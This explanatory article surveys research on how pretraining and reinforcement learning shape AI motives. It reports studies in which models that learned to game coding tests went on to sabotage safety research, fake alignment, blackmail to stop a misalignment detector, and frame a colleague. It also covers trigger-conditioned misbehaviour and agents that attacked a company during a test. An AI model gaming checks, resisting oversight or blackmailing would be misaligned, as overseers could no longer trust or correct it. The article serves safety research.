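The two theories fit together fairly well. Selection can only act on patterns that occur, and pretraining makes some patterns far more common than others. Helpful characters are common in human writing, so a little reward may be enough to bring one out. A model with a secret long-term plan might do equally well in training, but the plan would have to appear before reward could favour it. Unfortunately, scheming machines are also common in human writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret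 goal, and the model continued it with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. Reward is very unlikely to have taught it this goal.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also concedes that the theory leaves out reflection. A model that thinks about its own aims might change them for reasons unrelated to what training rewarded, and the post suggests this could be the main cause of AI motivations.

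### Could reward build new aims?

Reward can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has never seen any text, and so could not have copied its goals from a written character. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks that started with random connections to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, using only games the networks played against themselves.

It is unclear whether this also happens in a language model, which has characters to borrow from. Marks and colleagues think training will usually adapt an existing persona because that is easier than building something from nothing. They compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. But they expect the argument to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks unlike anything people write about, such as running a factory directly from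 its sensors.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether reward and other training after pretraining teach language models anything new. Marks and colleagues cite one in which models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. But these experiments tested abilities, and a model could learn a new ability without acquiring a new aim.

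A new aim might also be hard to recognise. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas and keeps whichever one holds the user's attention. None of the personas would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would act as if it did.

In their most interesting experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant solving a probability problem, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances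 across many versions of this test.

So later training had changed more than what the assistant says, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model still only predicts text. But the preference that appeared in the user's message was one the assistant already had, so it isn't evidence of a hidden aim behind the assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter. They add that the persona view didn't seem to them to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a lot. That is an impression from people who find the theory useful, and they offer no measurement to support it.

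An agent that wanted reward itself would be a clearer case of a new aim. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed mainly driven by a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This doesn't prove that they valued high scores for their own sake, because agents with different values would also need to understand the scoring if they saw passing the test as a step towards their own aims.

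### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is a useful test of these theories because it separates the behavior a reward reinforces from what a model might learn about character. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with loopholes in the grading, and the models learned to cheat. The models also began to behave badly in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to accept the aims of their training.

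The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a note to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main steps with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran, or looking for the test inputs and returning the expected answers. They trained the model with GRPO, and the models that learned to cheat ended up doing so nearly all the time.

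Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct in three settings. In the first, an AI auditor played out 101 scenarios with the model, and an AI judge scored it on eight kinds of bad behaviour. In the second, the model learned that its company was about to install a system that could detect misaligned AI, and it had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In the third, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to give the AI more influence. The overall score was the average of ten measures, eight from the first setting and one from each of the others.

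The original model's score works out at about 0.24, and the five runs in which the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The score rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Models told in a note that cheating was acceptable did cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

This supports the original finding, but the effect was not large. Without the blackmail test, which critics consider unrealistic, the score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. Other replications found weaker effects. In their 2026 experiments, Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, saw low rates of misconduct on nearly every test except the one about framing a colleague. Their models misbehaved most, on average, when the prompt asked them to cheat, which is the opposite of what inoculation should do. But the rates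 were so low and the uncertainty so wide that they drew no firm conclusion. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that training with only reinforcement learning produced reward hacking but not egregious misalignment. Cheating can evidently spread to other misconduct, but how far it spreads depends on details of the model and the training that nobody has fully identified.

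### What the rewarded act means

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by comparing it to a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act. The child's actions and the praise may be nearly the same in both cases, but they suggest different things about the child.

A simpler explanation is that the model might learn to misbehave only when the prompt contains the note, much as Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons learned to peck only when a tone was on. It would then seem well behaved in tests because the note is missing. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued in 2026 that this effect confounds the results of inoculation experiments. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, a model can pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains the right trigger.

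This could explain why the remedy works, but not why the misconduct spread. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever may also press similar levers, but conditioning gives no reason to expect that it will start stealing from other rats. Ending a program early and blackmailing an engineer have no sights, sounds or movements in common. The model connects them through the idea of someone who would do both, which it learned from text.

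Garcia's rats are perhaps the nearest parallel, because their existing biases also affected what they learned from an experience. But those biases were inherited and did not depend on whether anyone had given permission. Some animals do respond to intentions. In 2004 Josep Call and colleagues found that chimpanzees were more patient with a person who was trying but failing to give them food than with one who was teasing them. The experiment didn't test whether a rewarded act changes an animal's other behaviour differently depending on what the act means. That effect would require the animal to treat its own behaviour as evidence of what kind of animal it is.

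Jose and Stastny also asked whether a model could learn in advance that cheating is acceptable, so that developers would not need to add a note during training. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents in which cheating by AI helps developers find flaws in their tests, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. Judging by the model's statements, this worked, as the model defended cheating in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably.

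Then it learned to cheat, and its misconduct increased more than the original model's. These are the scores without the blackmail test:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the model trained on the documents reached only 0.334, so cheating accounts for most of the increase. They think pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and the documents strengthened this link instead of replacing it as intended. To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote another set in which AI systems that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents began to reason more in this way after it learned to cheat. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

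The researchers used one model, one set of tasks and only four or five runs for each condition, and they think more documents or better ones might work. Still, the result is hard to explain with a simple version of the persona view. If the assistant really believed cheating was harmless, cheating should not have suggested that the assistant was a bad character. As in Seligman's trouble with béarnaise sauce, a belief the learner could state and defend did not control what it learned from experience.

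### Predicting what else will change

Before training a model on one value, developers would like to know which of its other values will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, then gave the copies more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

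They measured each effect as a share of the possible change in that direction. If a model sided with honesty in 60 per cent of the relevant scenarios, and training on kindness raised this to 80 per cent, the effect was 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If training lowered it to 30 per cent instead, the effect was −0.3/0.6 = −0.5.

The similarity between descriptions of two values hardly predicted how much training on one would affect the other. The correlation between the similarity of the descriptions and the size of the effects was 0.05, where 1 would mean that both put all the pairs in the same order. Liu and colleagues then compared the patterns of activity inside a model when it acted on each value and when it acted against it. The best of these methods reached 0.45. No method of this kind could have scored much above 0.89, because it assumes, for example, that kindness affects honesty as much as honesty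 affects kindness.

In their pigeon experiments, Guttman and Kalish could measure the distance between two colours by wavelength. Language models also seem to have a scale of similarity between values, and it was much the same in all four models, but a developer can't infer it from the values' names. A correlation of 0.45 is a useful start, though many results would still surprise a developer.

Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of one model on different sets of six values, then added a message to the conversation that went against those values. Models whose six values were more alike internally, by the researchers' measure, were better at returning to them afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values did not reliably predict this.

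All these models learned from examples of good answers or from pairs of better and worse ones. None learned by trying answers and receiving rewards, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

Other recent studies found both harmful and beneficial effects. Liu and colleagues cite one in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, and another in which training on particular good traits improved behaviour broadly. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Cameron Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text produced a better-behaved assistant. But Jose and Stastny report that when Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar in midtraining, the benefits often disappeared after further training.

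### Back to the animal order?

Some researchers expect this order of learning to be temporary. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human text and will have to learn mainly from its own experience. They expect future agents to act over months or years and learn from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

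Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no real goal because predicting text doesn't change the world. He doubted that imitation was a good starting point for learning from experience. Squirrels don't go to school, he said, and he thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

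Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagreed a few weeks later. He pointed out that a zebra can run soon after birth, so it can't have learned to do so by trial and error. Animals start with what evolution has given them, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute. He thinks it produces a different kind of mind, more like a ghost made of human writing than an animal. He also criticized current reinforcement learning because a single score at the end strengthens a model's mistakes along with its good steps.

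Sutton's description fits a model that has only been pretrained, but it fits less well once the model has learned from thousands of tasks whose results it can affect. Karpathy is right that animals don't start from nothing. But a zebra inherits working legs, a fear of some things and a liking for others, without the concepts of zebras and lions that a language model gets from text. The model doesn't get hunger or fear from that text.

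AlphaProof suggests that the two orders can be combined, with human examples first and a lot of experience afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts something similar for language models, whose motivations may keep changing during use if they gain better memory and can keep learning. Such a model would still start with human concepts, but its initial characters might matter less the longer it learned from results.

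Byrnes, who forecasts brain-like agents that learn mainly from reward, expects a sharper break. He thinks the decent behaviour of today's language models comes largely from imitating people. If he is right about both, findings about personas will help little with such agents. In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, he argued that their proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved, because a capable agent could raise its reward by manipulating the user or the measurements. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust the reward function when it goes wrong, but by Byrnes's argument the agent could manipulate that feedback too.
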